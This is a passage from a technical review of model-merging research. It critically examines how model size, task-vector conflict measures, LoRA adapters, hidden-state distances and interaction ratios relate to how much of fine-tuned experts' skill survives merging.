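| 4 billion | 61.6 | 78.0 | 66.4 | 0.85 | 29% | 76% |

When the experts were fully trained, the largest model had the highest normalised accuracy after merging but kept the smallest share of its gain. When the experts trained for less time, it was best on both measures. The effect of size can therefore depend on how long the experts trained.

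Normalised accuracy can be misleading. With plain averaging of the fully trained experts, it rose from 0.21 for the smallest model to 0.58 for the largest, but the largest merged model scored 45.6 on maths, 16 points below its base model.

These results cover one subject and one model family. The experts clearly improved on their base models at every size in only one of the study's four accuracy tests, maths. On code, the two smaller experts were no better than their base models, so there was no gain for merging to preserve.

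Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, ran a larger study of the effect of model size. They evaluated 10,866 merged models, most of them based on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, and measured loss instead of accuracy. Their experts covered nine areas of maths, science and code. When they merged all nine, the average loss fell from 0.739 for the smallest model to 0.430 for the one with 32 billion weights. They conclude that larger models are easier to merge.

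Their theory shows why the fall in loss is not enough to establish this. Suppose that we average $k$ updates chosen at random from a pool with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The average has covariance $\Sigma/k$, so expanding the loss around the base model gives

$$\mathbb{E}[L]\approx L(\theta_0)+\nabla L(\theta_0)^{\top}\mu+\tfrac12\,\mu^{\top}H\mu+\frac{1}{2k}\,\text{tr}(H\Sigma),$$

where $H$ is the Hessian at the base. The first term is the base model's own loss, which is lower for larger models before anyone fine-tunes or merges them. The next two describe the effect of the average update. Only the last term measures the cost of differences between the updates, and it shrinks as the number of experts grows.

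Wang and colleagues found that the sum of the first three terms fell steadily with model size. The coefficient of the last term was small and mostly stayed flat or decreased slightly. Their evidence that the updates themselves combine better in larger models is therefore much weaker than their evidence that total loss falls. Like Yadav, Vu and colleagues, they found that the choice of method matters less at scale. With 32 billion weights and about eight experts, the losses of four methods differed by no more than about 2%.

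The largest models in these studies provide better evidence that size affects merging. *SimMerge* (Bolton, Aakanksha and colleagues, 2026) merged three experts at a time at each of two sizes of Cohere's Command A, 7 billion and 111 billion weights. A small neural network chose the merging method at each step. The merged models scored 16.0% below the expert for the task at 7 billion weights and 7.8% below it at 111 billion.

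Bolton and colleagues also compare the merged model with the other experts in the merge, which had not trained on the task. The merged models scored 17.7% higher than these experts at 7 billion weights and 42.7% higher at 111 billion. Together, the averages imply that merging kept roughly 44% of the task expert's advantage over the others at the smaller size and 78% at the larger. This estimate is crude because it combines averages of percentages. For pairs of 7-billion-weight models, the same calculation gives 56%, but Bolton and colleagues report 65%. The difference between the two sizes is still much larger than that error.

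The other experts are an imperfect substitute for the base model, because fine-tuning may have made them worse at tasks they were not trained on. Size and knowledge are also hard to separate, because larger models usually have more knowledge. The PaLM-2 study comes closest to separating them by comparing models of the same size with and without instruction tuning. However, it lacks the base scores needed to show how much of each expert's gain survived merging.

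## Conflict between updates measured in the weights

Experts can also lose skill in a merge because their updates conflict. The simplest way to look for conflict is to compare their task vectors, which requires the weights but not running a model. Researchers have looked for four signs: opposite changes to the same weight, the angle between task vectors, overlapping directions within a layer and, for LoRA adapters, the lack of a common basis. Each idea has led to its own merging method.

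### Opposite signs at the same weight

Addition cancels changes of opposite sign, and TIES tries to prevent this with a vote in which larger changes count for more. With two experts the vote is very simple, as McClendon points out. Where the signs agree, TIES averages the two changes, and where they differ, it keeps the larger one. For example, without trimming and with a coefficient of 1:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
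|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A's change | +0.6 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| Expert B's change | −0.4 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| Plain average | +0.1 | +0.15 | +0.2 |
| TIES | +0.6 | +0.5 | +0.2 |

This works well if task A depends mainly on weight 1 and task B on weight 2. But if task B also depends on weight 1, TIES is worse for task B than averaging, because the merged weight is 1.0 away from expert B's value instead of 0.5. TIES assumes that the larger change is more important.

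The number of sign conflicts is a poor predictor of how badly a merge will go. Two unrelated updates disagree in sign at about half of the weights that both change. McClendon's two reinforcement-learning adapters agreed in sign at 51.9% of these weights, close to chance, yet the merged model completed about as many tasks as a jointly trained one. Wu and colleagues' maths and programming models merged badly even though their updates had opposite signs at only 1.9% of their weights.

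The number of sign conflicts also depends on the coordinates. The updates (1, 1) and (1, −1) have opposite signs at the second weight. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns them into (1.41, 0) and (0, −1.41), which don't conflict anywhere. One can rotate a transformer's residual stream without changing its outputs, so equivalent versions of the same experts can have different numbers of sign conflicts.

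### The angle between task vectors

The cosine similarity of two task vectors does not change under rotation:

$$\cos(\tau_A,\tau_B)=\frac{\tau_A\cdot\tau_B}{\lVert\tau_A\rVert\,\lVert\tau_B\rVert}.$$

Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for different tasks are usually close to orthogonal, and suggested that this is why adding them causes little interference. Marczak and colleagues tested the idea on image tasks by comparing each task vector with the merged one. They found no clear correlation between the cosine similarity of the two vectors and the share of the task's gain kept after merging. Some tasks with nearly the same cosine similarity kept very different shares.

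One reason may be that agreement in one direction can hide disagreement in another. Suppose two experts change a layer as follows:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

If two experts' updates are $(2,1)$ and $(1,-2)$, their cosine is zero, because $2\times1+1\times(-2)=0$. But the updates reinforce each other in the first direction, and in the second their sum reverses the first expert's change.

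Xiong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) argue theoretically for orthogonal updates in *Multi-Task Model Merging via Adaptive Weight Disentanglement*. Expert B's update changes task A's loss by $\lambda\,\nabla L_A(\theta_0)\cdot\tau_B$, to first order around the base model. They replace the gradient with a negative multiple of $\tau_A$, since fine-tuning moves against the gradient. The change in loss is then proportional to $-\tau_A\cdot\tau_B$, which is zero when the updates are orthogonal.

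However, the same formula implies that a positive overlap lowers task A's loss, so it can't explain why overlap would be harmful. The explanation also needs the curvature, which Xiong and colleagues leave out. Once expert A reaches the lowest point along a direction, moving further along it raises the loss again.

### When overlap helps and when it harms

Even updates that agree can do harm if the coefficient is too large. Suppose that two experts each take one step in the same direction and that both tasks' losses are lowest after that step. Averaging the experts is then ideal, but adding their updates at full strength overshoots by a whole step, which can be as bad as not moving at all. If the two tasks need steps in opposite directions, equal weighting cancels both.

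Larger merges have a further problem when the experts' updates share some directions but not others. Suppose eight experts each move one step in a shared direction and one step in a private direction that affects only their own task. Task arithmetic with coefficient $\lambda$ moves the merged network $8\lambda$ steps in the shared direction and $\lambda$ steps in each private one. The ideal coefficient is 1/8 for the shared direction and 1 for the private ones. If each task is equally sensitive to both of its directions, the best compromise is about 0.14, which keeps only 14% of each private change even though none of the updates conflict.

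### Changing the angle on purpose

Xiong and colleagues' method, adaptive weight disentanglement (AWD), subtracts the same vector $\delta$ from every task vector. The method optimises $\delta$ to bring the cosines between the resulting vectors closer to zero, with a penalty on the length of $\delta$ so that each expert stays nearly the same. Xiong and colleagues also ran the procedure in reverse to make the task vectors more similar. The table shows average accuracy on eight image tasks after merging with task arithmetic.

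| Task vectors | ViT-B/32 experts | Merged | ViT-L/14 experts | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.8% | 69.1% | 94.2% | 84.5% |
| Less similar | 90.9% | 75.2% | 94.4% | 87.5% |
| More similar | 90.6% | 31.8% | 94.4% | 55.5% |

The experts' accuracy hardly changed, so worse experts can't explain the collapse in the last row. This is stronger evidence than a correlation across tasks, because Xiong and colleagues changed the task vectors deliberately.

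But subtracting $\delta$ from eight task vectors changes more than the angles between them. It also shifts the merged weights by $8\lambda\delta$, so a vector too small to affect any one expert can have a large effect on the merge. Task arithmetic uses only the sum of the task vectors. If we add a vector to one expert and subtract it from another, the angle between them changes but the merged network stays the same. The angle therefore can't cause the harm in task arithmetic. The experiment shows that adding a shared component to every expert is harmful, probably because the merge overshoots in that direction.

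Two other results fit this explanation. First, the merges of more similar vectors scored below the base models' 48.0% and 64.5%. A small enough coefficient would have prevented that, but Xiong and colleagues' tuning range started at 0.3. Second, with coefficients of 0.2 or less, ordinary AWD did no better than task arithmetic.

### Overlapping directions within a layer

Gargiulo and colleagues measure conflict one layer at a time. Using the joint matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ from their TSV method, they define singular task interference as

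$$\text{STI}=\big\lVert(U^{\top}U-I)\,\Sigma\,(V^{\top}V-I)\big\rVert_1 .$$

The first bracket contains the overlaps between output directions, and the last contains the overlaps between input directions. If two experts have one piece each, with a cosine of $p$ between their output directions and $q$ between their input directions, the score is proportional to $|pq|$. It is therefore zero unless the updates overlap in both their inputs and their outputs.

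The cosine between these two updates is $pq$, without the absolute value. STI therefore gives the same score to updates that reinforce each other and updates that cancel. Gargiulo and colleagues acknowledge in a supplement that overlap can be constructive or destructive.

Crisostomi reports that TSV reduced this score and improved accuracy in merges of 8, 14 and 20 tasks. TSV discards weak pieces and makes the rest orthogonal. The two steps together helped more than the sum of their separate effects, because fewer pieces are easier to make orthogonal.

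Marczak and colleagues instead ask how much of an expert's update lies in the main directions of the merged update. If $U_k$ contains the $k$ strongest output directions of the merged update, their subspace alignment ratio for expert $t$ is

$$\text{SAR}=\frac{\lVert U_kU_k^{\top}\Delta_t\rVert}{\lVert\Delta_t\rVert},$$

with $k$ just large enough to reproduce the merged update to within 5%. For task arithmetic, the ratio ranged from 0.75 to 0.87 and had a correlation of 0.88 with the share of gain kept.

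Tasks whose updates overlapped more with those of other tasks tended to merge better here. Digits and traffic signs had similar updates, as did two sets of satellite photographs, and these tasks kept most of their gains. The updates for cars, textures and scenes overlapped less with the others, and these tasks did worse. However, the correlation rests on only eight tasks, which also differ in other ways, such as how well the base model already performed on them.

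The remedy, called isotropic merging or Iso-C, takes the SVD of the summed updates and replaces every singular value with their mean, $\bar\sigma$:

$$\Delta_{\text{Iso-C}}=\bar\sigma\,UV^{\top}.$$

In the example with eight experts, this gives the shared and private directions equal strength. If those directions are orthogonal, a suitable coefficient fully restores every expert's change. A second version, Iso-CTS, also replaces the weakest fifth of the directions with ones that matter to individual tasks. The table gives average accuracy for ViT-B/32.

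| | 8 tasks | 14 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48.3% | 57.2% | 56.1% |
| Task arithmetic | 70.8% | 65.3% | 60.5% |
| TSV | 85.9% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| Iso-C | 86.3% | 80.3% | 75.5% |
| Iso-CTS | 86.2% | 81.7% | 78.1% |
| Experts | 92.8% | 90.9% | 91.3% |

Task-specific directions become more useful as the number of tasks grows, presumably because the summed update represents unusual tasks less and less well.

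Marczak and colleagues also gradually made the singular values equal. Accuracy rose on every task, and so did the alignment ratio. But the ratio had to rise, because this procedure keeps the directions the same and only increases $k$, and a larger set of directions always contains at least as much of an expert's update. The experiment is good evidence that balancing the singular values improves accuracy, but not that alignment is the reason.

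*Subspace-Boosted Model Merging* (2025) seems to give the opposite advice, since it selects experts whose directions overlap as little as possible. Both findings can be right, because similar tasks may help each other while their combined strength outweighs the other tasks.

### Separating common and unique directions

Wang, Zou and Li (2026), in *Separating Common and Unique Directions for Model Merging*, try to solve the problem of shared and private directions before merging. For each layer they find one set of input directions $v_k$ for all the experts, and measure how strongly each expert changes the layer's response to each direction, $\lVert\Delta_iv_k\rVert$. Directions with similar strengths across experts count as common, and directions that one or a few experts dominate count as unique. An existing method $\mathcal F$ merges the common parts $C_i$, while the unique parts $R_i$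 get their own coefficient:

$$\Delta_{\text{merged}}=\mathcal F(C_1,\dots,C_T)+\beta\sum_iR_i .$$

In two example layers, the 10% of directions with the most uneven strengths accounted for 53% and 77% of the total strength. Handling these directions badly would therefore affect much of what the experts learned.

The separation improved 42 of 44 combinations of base model and merging method. For task arithmetic on eight image tasks with ViT-B/32, normalised accuracy rose from 71.8% to 85.0%. The largest gain was 22.5 points, for TIES on RoBERTa-Large, while TIES on Llama-3.1-8B rose only from 93.7% to 94.1%. Some of the improvement may come just from having a second coefficient. TSV reached 92.3% in Gargiulo and colleagues' test with the same eight image tasks and model size, although task arithmetic also scored higher in that test, at 76.6% rather than 71.8%.

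Wang, Zou and Li would also count an input direction as common if two experts respond to it equally strongly but push the output in opposite ways, even though the two changes could cancel.

### Orthogonal updates can still interact

Updates can interact even if they have no weights in common. Suppose a network multiplies its input $x$ by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$, and both weights are 1 in the base model. Fine-tuning raises $w_1$ to 1.5 in expert A and $w_2$ to 2 in expert B, so their outputs are $1.5x$ and $2x$. A merged network with both updates outputs $3x$, not the $2.5x$ expected from adding the two effects, because the second layer multiplies the output of the first. None of the measures above would detect this interaction.

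Stoica and colleagues give an example with a worse outcome, using the network $w_2\,\text{relu}(w_1x)$ and a base with both weights at 0. The task vectors (1, 1) and (−1, 1) are orthogonal, but adding them sets $w_1$ to 0, so the merged network outputs 0 for every input. However, no single network could match both experts, because they give conflicting outputs for the same inputs.

*Orthogonal Yet Coupled* deals with a different problem, where the orthogonal parts belong to the same expert's update. It splits each update into a part that reorients the base model's weight matrix and a part that changes the matrix's structure. Plain addition gives the same result with or without this split, but TIES does not, because it votes on the sum of the two parts.

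Suppose expert 1's two parts change a weight by +0.3 and −0.5, and expert 2's by +0.1 and +0.2. The totals are −0.2 and +0.3. TIES discards all of expert 1's change, including the +0.3 that has the same sign as expert 2's change.

In a test with five Llama-3.1-8B experts, the researchers varied the strength of the structural part. Applying TIES to the parts separately gave a higher average on maths and programming at every strength they tried above zero. With LoRA experts, their full method, DiGA, averaged 59.2, compared with 57.9 for TIES, 60.2 for the experts and 46.2 for the base model. DiGA also removes overlap between experts and rescales the result, so separating the parts accounts for only some of this improvement.

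### Why LoRA adapters often merge worse

Stoica and colleagues passed the same inputs through different experts' updates and compared the resulting activations. The activations were very similar for fully fine-tuned experts and much less similar for LoRA experts. This fits their suspicion that low-rank adapters extract unrelated features. KnOTS is meant to correct this by giving the adapters a common basis. The table shows normalised accuracy for rank-16 adapters.

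| Experts | Task arithmetic | TIES | KnOTS with TIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, eight image tasks | 63.7% | 63.7% | 68.0% |
| ViT-L/14, eight image tasks | 74.4% | 75.2% | 78.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, six language tasks | 90.2% | 90.0% | 92.9% |

The normalised accuracies in the first row overstate how much of the adapters' gains survived merging, because the unmodified ViT-B/32 would already score about 60% with the base accuracies that Xiong and colleagues report. On that basis, task arithmetic kept only about 9% of the adapters' gains and KnOTS about 20%, whereas task arithmetic kept about half the gains of Xiong and colleagues' fully fine-tuned experts. The language adapters did much better, perhaps because all six tasks involve judging whether one statement follows from another.

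Low rank can't be the whole explanation. Horoi and colleagues' adapters for the same image tasks merged considerably better, so training settings matter too. The adapters could also use entirely separate directions, since eight rank-16 updates need at most 128 of the 768 directions in a layer. Even then they could still interfere, because an adapter responds to any input that has a component along its input directions, including inputs from other tasks.

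The evidence for a common basis is also mixed. KnOTS raised the normalised accuracy of TIES from 58.6% to 64.6% at rank 4, but it still added about 4 points at rank 768, where the updates had no rank limit. *PACT* (2026), which isn't specific to LoRA, came close to KnOTS on the same adapters when combined with task arithmetic, and did better with Iso-C.

### When task vectors interact

Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, measured interaction through a language model's outputs and then checked whether the weights could predict it. They merged pairs of experts with coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ between 0 and 1.2. If $\ell(\alpha,\beta)$ is the list of scores that the merged model gives to possible next word-pieces, the scores without any interaction would be

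$$\ell_{\text{add}}=\ell(\alpha,0)+\ell(0,\beta)-\ell(0,0).$$

This is the same calculation that gave $2.5x$ in the example above. Zhu and colleagues converted the scores to probabilities, measured the merged model's distance from this prediction, and divided it by the merged model's distance from the base model. A ratio of zero means the effects add up exactly, but the merge could still be harmful because expert B's update could damage task A by itself.

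They trained every expert with three random seeds and rescaled the task vectors to the same length. Their main comparison was between merging a code expert with a safety expert and merging it with a maths expert. The table shows, in percentage points, how much higher the ratio was for code and safety than for code and maths.

| Prompts | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 0.5B, full fine-tuning | Llama-3.1 8B |
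|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.0 | – | – |
| Code | 6.2 | 6.0 | 9.5 | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| Instructions | 5.3 | 7.6 | 10.6 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Safety | 5.5 | 2.0 | 3.9 | – | – |

The models in the first three columns and the last were fine-tuned with LoRA. The difference on code and instruction prompts appeared in every model and with every seed, so it isn't specific to LoRA or to one model family. But on maths prompts the difference was close to zero in the two smaller models.

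The format of the prompt mattered just as much. On a set of public code prompts, the difference was 6.9 points. It fell to 0.3 when Zhu and colleagues put the same prompts in the template used to train the adapters. In a chat template not used in training, it rose to 12.5, although they had predicted that it would disappear there too. Tests of whether the generated programs worked showed no clear difference between the two pairs. The method also gave no meaningful results for TIES merges, because its prediction assumes that merging adds the updates.

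Before training experts for summarisation and translation, Zhu and colleagues predicted which pairs of experts would interact more. All eight of their main comparisons matched the predictions when averaged over six kinds of prompt, but only four did on code prompts alone and only three on maths prompts. The overall result is also weaker evidence than eight out of eight suggests, because the pairs share experts, and the lowest p-value the design could produce was 0.083.

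A high ratio isn't necessarily a bad sign. The ratio was 0.1% to 0.5% for random updates of the same length and 8.5% for the code and safety pair, but it was 9.3% for two experts trained on the same task with different seeds. Zhu and colleagues suggest that curvature is partly responsible, since adding two similar updates moves the model twice as far in one direction.

Cosine similarity, sign conflicts and the overlap of singular directions between the experts' weights failed to predict the interaction for pairs that included a new task. Each measure gives a pair of experts a single value, whatever the prompt, so it can't capture an interaction that appears on code prompts but not on maths prompts.

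## Conflict between models measured in their activations

One can run the fine-tuned models on some examples and compare their hidden states instead of their weights. This takes a little data and computation, but it measures what the updates do inside the network.

### Merging collapse

Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) introduced the term "merging collapse" in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*. Merging collapse occurs when performance drops severely on at least one task after merging, although each expert works well on its own. They fine-tuned eight base models, the largest with 14 billion weights, on eight tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. For each base model, they merged the eight experts with averaging, task arithmetic, TIES, DARE and SLERP, which averages along an arc between the weights instead of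 a straight line.

They also drew 25 groups of eight adapters from Lots-of-LoRAs and merged each group with averaging, task arithmetic and TIES. In about two-thirds of the groups, at least one task scored more than 30% below its expert. Only one group stayed within 10% of the experts' scores on every task.

The table shows accuracy on the GLUE tasks for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Task | Expert | Averaging | TIES | DARE |
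|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 96.0 | 94.5 | 94.4 | 0.0 |
| Entailment (RTE) | 89.9 | 88.1 | 89.5 | 47.7 |
| Entailment (MNLI) | 90.8 | 86.1 | 88.2 | 27.0 |
| Grammar (CoLA) | 86.1 | 82.5 | 62.2 | 0.0 |
| Does a text answer a question? (QNLI) | 95.3 | 88.3 | 64.4 | 50.5 |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 88.0 | 74.0 | 55.4 | 31.6 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 88.0 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| Pronouns (WNLI) | 78.9 | 19.7 | 16.9 | 43.7 |

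Some of these scores may have a cause other than lost skill. The sentiment task has two possible answers, so guessing would give about 50%. A score of 0.0 probably means the scoring program didn't recognise the merged model's answers. On the duplicate-question task, all five methods scored exactly 63.2%, as if the merged models gave every pair of questions the same answer.

Cao and colleagues then tested whether losses differed between tasks, or between methods, by more than chance would explain. For the GLUE experts, the p-value was about $2\times10^{-36}$ for the task and 0.575 for the method. For the LoRA groups, the values were about $2\times10^{-7}$ and 0.987. They conclude that collapse depends on the tasks and hardly at all on the merging method.

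The first half of this conclusion is probably right, but the p-value overstates the evidence because the same experts appear in the merges of all five methods, so the results are not independent. The second half is doubtful. Averaged over the eight base models, DARE lost about 42% of the experts' accuracy and plain averaging lost about 21%. With 64 results per method and the paper's reported spreads, this gap should be highly significant, so the test may have left out some of the data.

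The choice of merging method also affects results on individual tasks. For Qwen2.5-3B, TIES beat averaging by eight points on paraphrases but scored 17 points lower on QNLI. Averaging scores over tasks partly cancels such differences. The study also leaves out TSV, which kept far more of the experts' gain than task arithmetic did in Gargiulo and colleagues' image tests.

The paper also uses only one fixed set of eight tasks, so we can't tell whether a task merges badly with any partner or only with these. It doesn't give the base models' accuracies either, so we can't calculate what share of each gain from fine-tuning remained after merging.

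### Distance between hidden states

To look for a cause, Cao and colleagues merged all 28 pairs of the Qwen2.5-3B experts with each of the five methods. They compared the losses with four measures of conflict between weights, including sign conflicts and cosine similarity. They also ran every expert on the same 40 examples, five from each task, and measured the average distance between the last-layer hidden states of each pair of experts.

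Pairs of models whose hidden states were further apart lost more when merged. This correlation was significant for averaging and SLERP (p = 0.001) and for task arithmetic and TIES (p = 0.006), but not for DARE (p = 0.145). None of the weight measures correlated significantly with the loss under any method (p = 0.085 to 0.979).

The paper reports only p-values, but these imply the correlations, given that there are 28 pairs. A p-value of 0.001 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.59, and 0.006 to about 0.51, so hidden-state distance accounts for a quarter to a third of the variation in loss. The best weight measure had a correlation of about 0.33, just below the 0.37 needed for significance. Hidden-state distance correlates more strongly with loss, but 28 pairs are too few to show that the weights contain no information about it.

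The 28 pairs also come from only eight experts, each of which appears in seven pairs, so a single expert that has unusual hidden states and also merges badly can produce a correlation almost by itself. The pronoun expert had the hidden states furthest from the others' and the largest losses.

The losses on the pronoun task are also the least reliable. Every accuracy the paper reports for it is a multiple of 1/71, which suggests that the test set has only 71 questions, so one question changes the score by 1.4 points. After averaging, the 14-billion-weight model got 9 of the 71 right (12.7%), while guessing would get about 35. The model must be giving systematically wrong answers or answers that the scoring program rejects. Cao and colleagues don't report the correlations without this task.

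In merges of eight models, each task's difficulty score is the reciprocal of its average similarity to the other tasks, with similarities between 0 and 1 computed from the distances. On GLUE, this score had a correlation of about 0.89 with the smallest loss under any merging method. But the pronoun task scored 4.89 and duplicate questions 2.51, while the other six tasks all scored between 1.47 and 1.78. Among those six, the correlation is about 0.6, which could easily arise by chance with so few tasks.

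Some LoRA adapters also had large losses despite low scores. In one group, the task with the highest difficulty score, 8.15, lost 68% to 79% of its expert's performance, depending on the method. But another task in that group lost 30% to 58% with a score of only 1.62, while a task with a score of 2.78 lost 7% to 16%. A high score seems to identify an extreme outlier, but a low score doesn't guarantee a good merge. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues included four activation measures in their study of 190 pairs of image experts, and found that no single measure was a good predictor of how well a pair merged.

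To repair a poor merge, Cao and colleagues suggest changing the combination of experts before changing the method. In one group, where an adapter had lost 70.8% under TIES, they tried replacing it with adapters that had more similar hidden states. The group's worst loss fell to 17.8% with one replacement and 19.1% with another. They didn't test random replacements, though, and almost any substitute for the worst adapter would probably have helped.

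### The rate-distortion theorem

Cao and colleagues also offer an explanation based on rate-distortion theory, the study of how many bits are needed to reproduce something within a given error. A merged network must replace all $N$ experts without information about which one the user wants. The theorem concerns how closely the merged network's hidden states can match those of all the experts.

Let $h(x;\theta)$ be the hidden state for input $x$, a vector of $d$ numbers. Define the distance between two experts, and the largest such distance, as

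$$d(i,j)^2=\mathbb{E}_x\lVert h(x;\theta_i)-h(x;\theta_j)\rVert^2,\qquad \Delta=\max_{i,j}d(i,j).$$

The distortion of a merged network $\hat\theta$ is its mean squared distance from the expert that it matches worst:

$$\delta(\hat\theta)=\max_i\,\mathbb{E}_x\lVert h(x;\hat\theta)-h(x;\theta_i)\rVert^2 .$$

According to the theorem, the smallest achievable distortion is $\Delta^2/4$, some weighted average of the experts achieves at most $\frac{d}{2(d+1)}\Delta^2$, and a distortion below $\Delta^2/4$ requires at least $\log_2N$ bits to identify the right expert.

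The proof that no network can do better than $\Delta^2/4$ is sound, because if two experts are a distance $\Delta$ apart, no network can be closer than $\Delta/2$ to both. The bound holds however the merged network was produced, even by retraining.

But $\Delta^2/4$ is only a lower bound, and most sets of experts can't reach it. If the hidden states of three experts form an equilateral triangle with side $\Delta$, the best position is the centre, $\Delta/\sqrt3$ from each corner, so the smallest distortion is $\Delta^2/3$. With many dimensions and many experts, the minimum can approach $\Delta^2/2$. The largest distance therefore determines the minimum only to within a factor of two and, contrary to the theorem, doesn't "completely" characterise mergeability.

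The paper's introduction wrongly presents $\frac{d}{2(d+1)}\Delta^2$ as a limit that no weighted average can beat. The midpoint between two experts has a distortion of $\Delta^2/4$ in any number of dimensions, which is below this supposed limit whenever $d$ is greater than 1. The claim about bits is also too strong. If four experts form two tight pairs, one bit is enough to choose the right pair, rather than $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits.

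The proof also wrongly assumes that if the loss stays low on every weighted average of the experts, then the hidden state of an average is the average of the hidden states. Suppose that a network contains a unit with value $w_2w_1x$ that doesn't affect the output. Moving the weights $(w_1,w_2)$ in a straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1) never changes the loss, but the unit is 0 at both ends and $x/4$ at the midpoint.

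In *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023) proved that if hidden states change linearly, up to a scaling factor, along the straight line between the weights of two accurate networks, the error stays low along that line. In their experiments, low loss and linear hidden states occurred together, but only for networks trained on the same task. For experts on different tasks, Zhou, Chen and colleagues found nearly linear hidden states even when the loss did not stay low along the line. So the linearity that the proof requires may often hold, but low loss along the line does not explain it.

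Two other features of the theorem limit what it can explain. It assumes that every weighted average of the experts has a low loss, which rules out collapse for the averages it describes. It also requires the merged network to resemble every expert on every input. A weight-disentangled network could keep both skills in full by matching expert A on task A's inputs and expert B on task B's inputs, but its distortion would still be large because it would differ from B on A's inputs.

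The sound part of the theorem suggests that if no single hidden state can serve two experts on the same input, the merged network needs extra information about which expert to follow. A router or a small set of task-specific weights could supply that information.

### Compatible specialisation

Pari, Jelassi and Agrawal (2024), in *Collective Model Intelligence Requires Compatible Specialization*, tracked hidden states during fine-tuning. They trained one copy of GPT-2, with 124 million weights, on maths word problems and another on code. They then tested combinations of the two on writing code that solves maths problems, which needs both skills.

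To combine the experts, they kept both sets of feed-forward layers, the only parts that fine-tuning had changed, and mixed their outputs:

$$h^{(\ell)}=\alpha\,E_A^{(\ell)}\big(h^{(\ell-1)}\big)+(1-\alpha)\,E_B^{(\ell)}\big(h^{(\ell-1)}\big).$$

This method combines models without adding or averaging their weights, so changes to the same weight can't cancel. The combined model's loss on the joint task still followed the familiar pattern of falling quickly at first and then rising gradually, while each expert kept improving on its own task.

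Over the same period, the experts' hidden states became less alike. Pari and colleagues measured this with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks arrange the same set of inputs relative to one another. Rotating or rescaling all of a network's hidden states doesn't change the CKA score. Similarity fell both on the joint task and on ordinary web text of the kind used in pretraining. The combined loss was lowest at an intermediate similarity, when the experts had learned something but had not yet become too different.

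This is consistent with the results on long fine-tuning, and it shows that the decline doesn't require conflict between added weights. But it is weak evidence that drifting hidden states cause the decline, since anything else that changes steadily during training would have the same relation to the loss. The experts also trained at a learning rate of 0.0008, ten times the rate Pari and colleagues used to fine-tune a model directly on the target tasks. This high rate may have exaggerated the drift.

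Pari and colleagues found that more flexible ways of combining models worked better. They trained routers that set the mixture separately for each token. Using a router in every layer beat using one for the whole network, and adding the base model as a third option helped further. Letting a router also choose the experts' next layer lowered the loss again, but adding a third layer helped little. Layers far apart in the network had very different hidden states, which may be why their outputs were hard to mix.

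Even the best routing had a higher loss than the base model fine-tuned on the same target data used to train the routers. On the joint task, the loss was 1.17 with routing and 1.04 with fine-tuning. On two coding tasks, where both experts were coding models, the losses were 1.10 versus 0.91 and 1.36 versus 1.01.

Pari and colleagues tried to stop the hidden states from drifting by mixing pretraining data into the fine-tuning, but the routed model got slightly worse, with a loss of 1.35 compared with 1.30. They conclude that experts need "compatible specialization": each should have its own skills and also a way to exchange information with the others. They propose that models communicate through inputs and outputs such as text, as programs use a software library without touching its internals. They don't build such a system, and it would give up the main advantage of merging, a single network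 that needs no more compute to run than one expert.

### Interference read from the outputs

Measuring interference directly in the outputs may be preferable, since hidden states are only an intermediate step between the weights and the answers. Zhu and colleagues did this with the interaction ratio, which compares a merged model's predictions with the sum of the experts' separate effects. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (Zhu, August 2026) tested whether a high ratio means a bad merge. Zhu wrote down 81 predictions before collecting the relevant data and reported the failed ones too.

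The experiments mostly used rank-16 adapters for Qwen2.5-1.5B, with three training runs for each of six tasks. When Zhu merged two tasks at a coefficient of 1, using prompts in the adapters' training template, the ratio was about 0.003. With six tasks it was 0.82, about 250 times as high, but the average drop in the score on code tasks only rose from 0.06 to 0.12. When Zhu raised the coefficient to 1.5 with six tasks, the score fell from about 0.9 for the code experts to 0.40, 0.19 and 0.67 in the three runs.

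Zhu then compared four merging methods in that setting, and again on Qwen2.5-7B with three adapters and a coefficient of 2. The table's distance column shows the average distance between the merged model's hidden states and those of the experts.

| Method | 1.5B: code score | 1.5B: interaction ratio | 1.5B: hidden-state distance | 7B: maths score | 7B: code score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIES | 0.84 | 0.93 | 26.7 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
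| Trimming only | 0.73 | 0.77 | 31.2 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.42 | 0.64 | 38.1 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| DARE | 0.18 | 0.68 | 44.7 | 0.31 | 0.06 |

On the smaller model, the best method had the highest interaction ratio. Choosing the merge with the least measured interference would have meant choosing task arithmetic, which had half the code score of TIES. Part of this reversal comes from how the ratio is calculated for each method. When Zhu compared all four methods with the same additive prediction, their ratios differed by at most 0.015, so the ratio gave almost no indication of which method was better.

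Hidden-state distance ranked the methods correctly on both models. The interaction ratio was also usually right in the 7B tests, but its values were very close together for the most damaged merges. The comparison covers only four methods, and the 7B merges met Zhu's threshold for collapse in only one of three runs. Zhu measured the distance between the merged model and its experts, which requires merging first, whereas Cao and colleagues measured the distance between experts before merging. The two results are consistent, but neither directly confirms the other.

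### Why the prompt format hides interference

Zhu and colleagues found that the difference in interaction between two pairs of experts almost disappeared with the instruction template used in training, but not with an unfamiliar chat template. They trace the effect to the denominator of the ratio, which is the merged model's distance from the base model.

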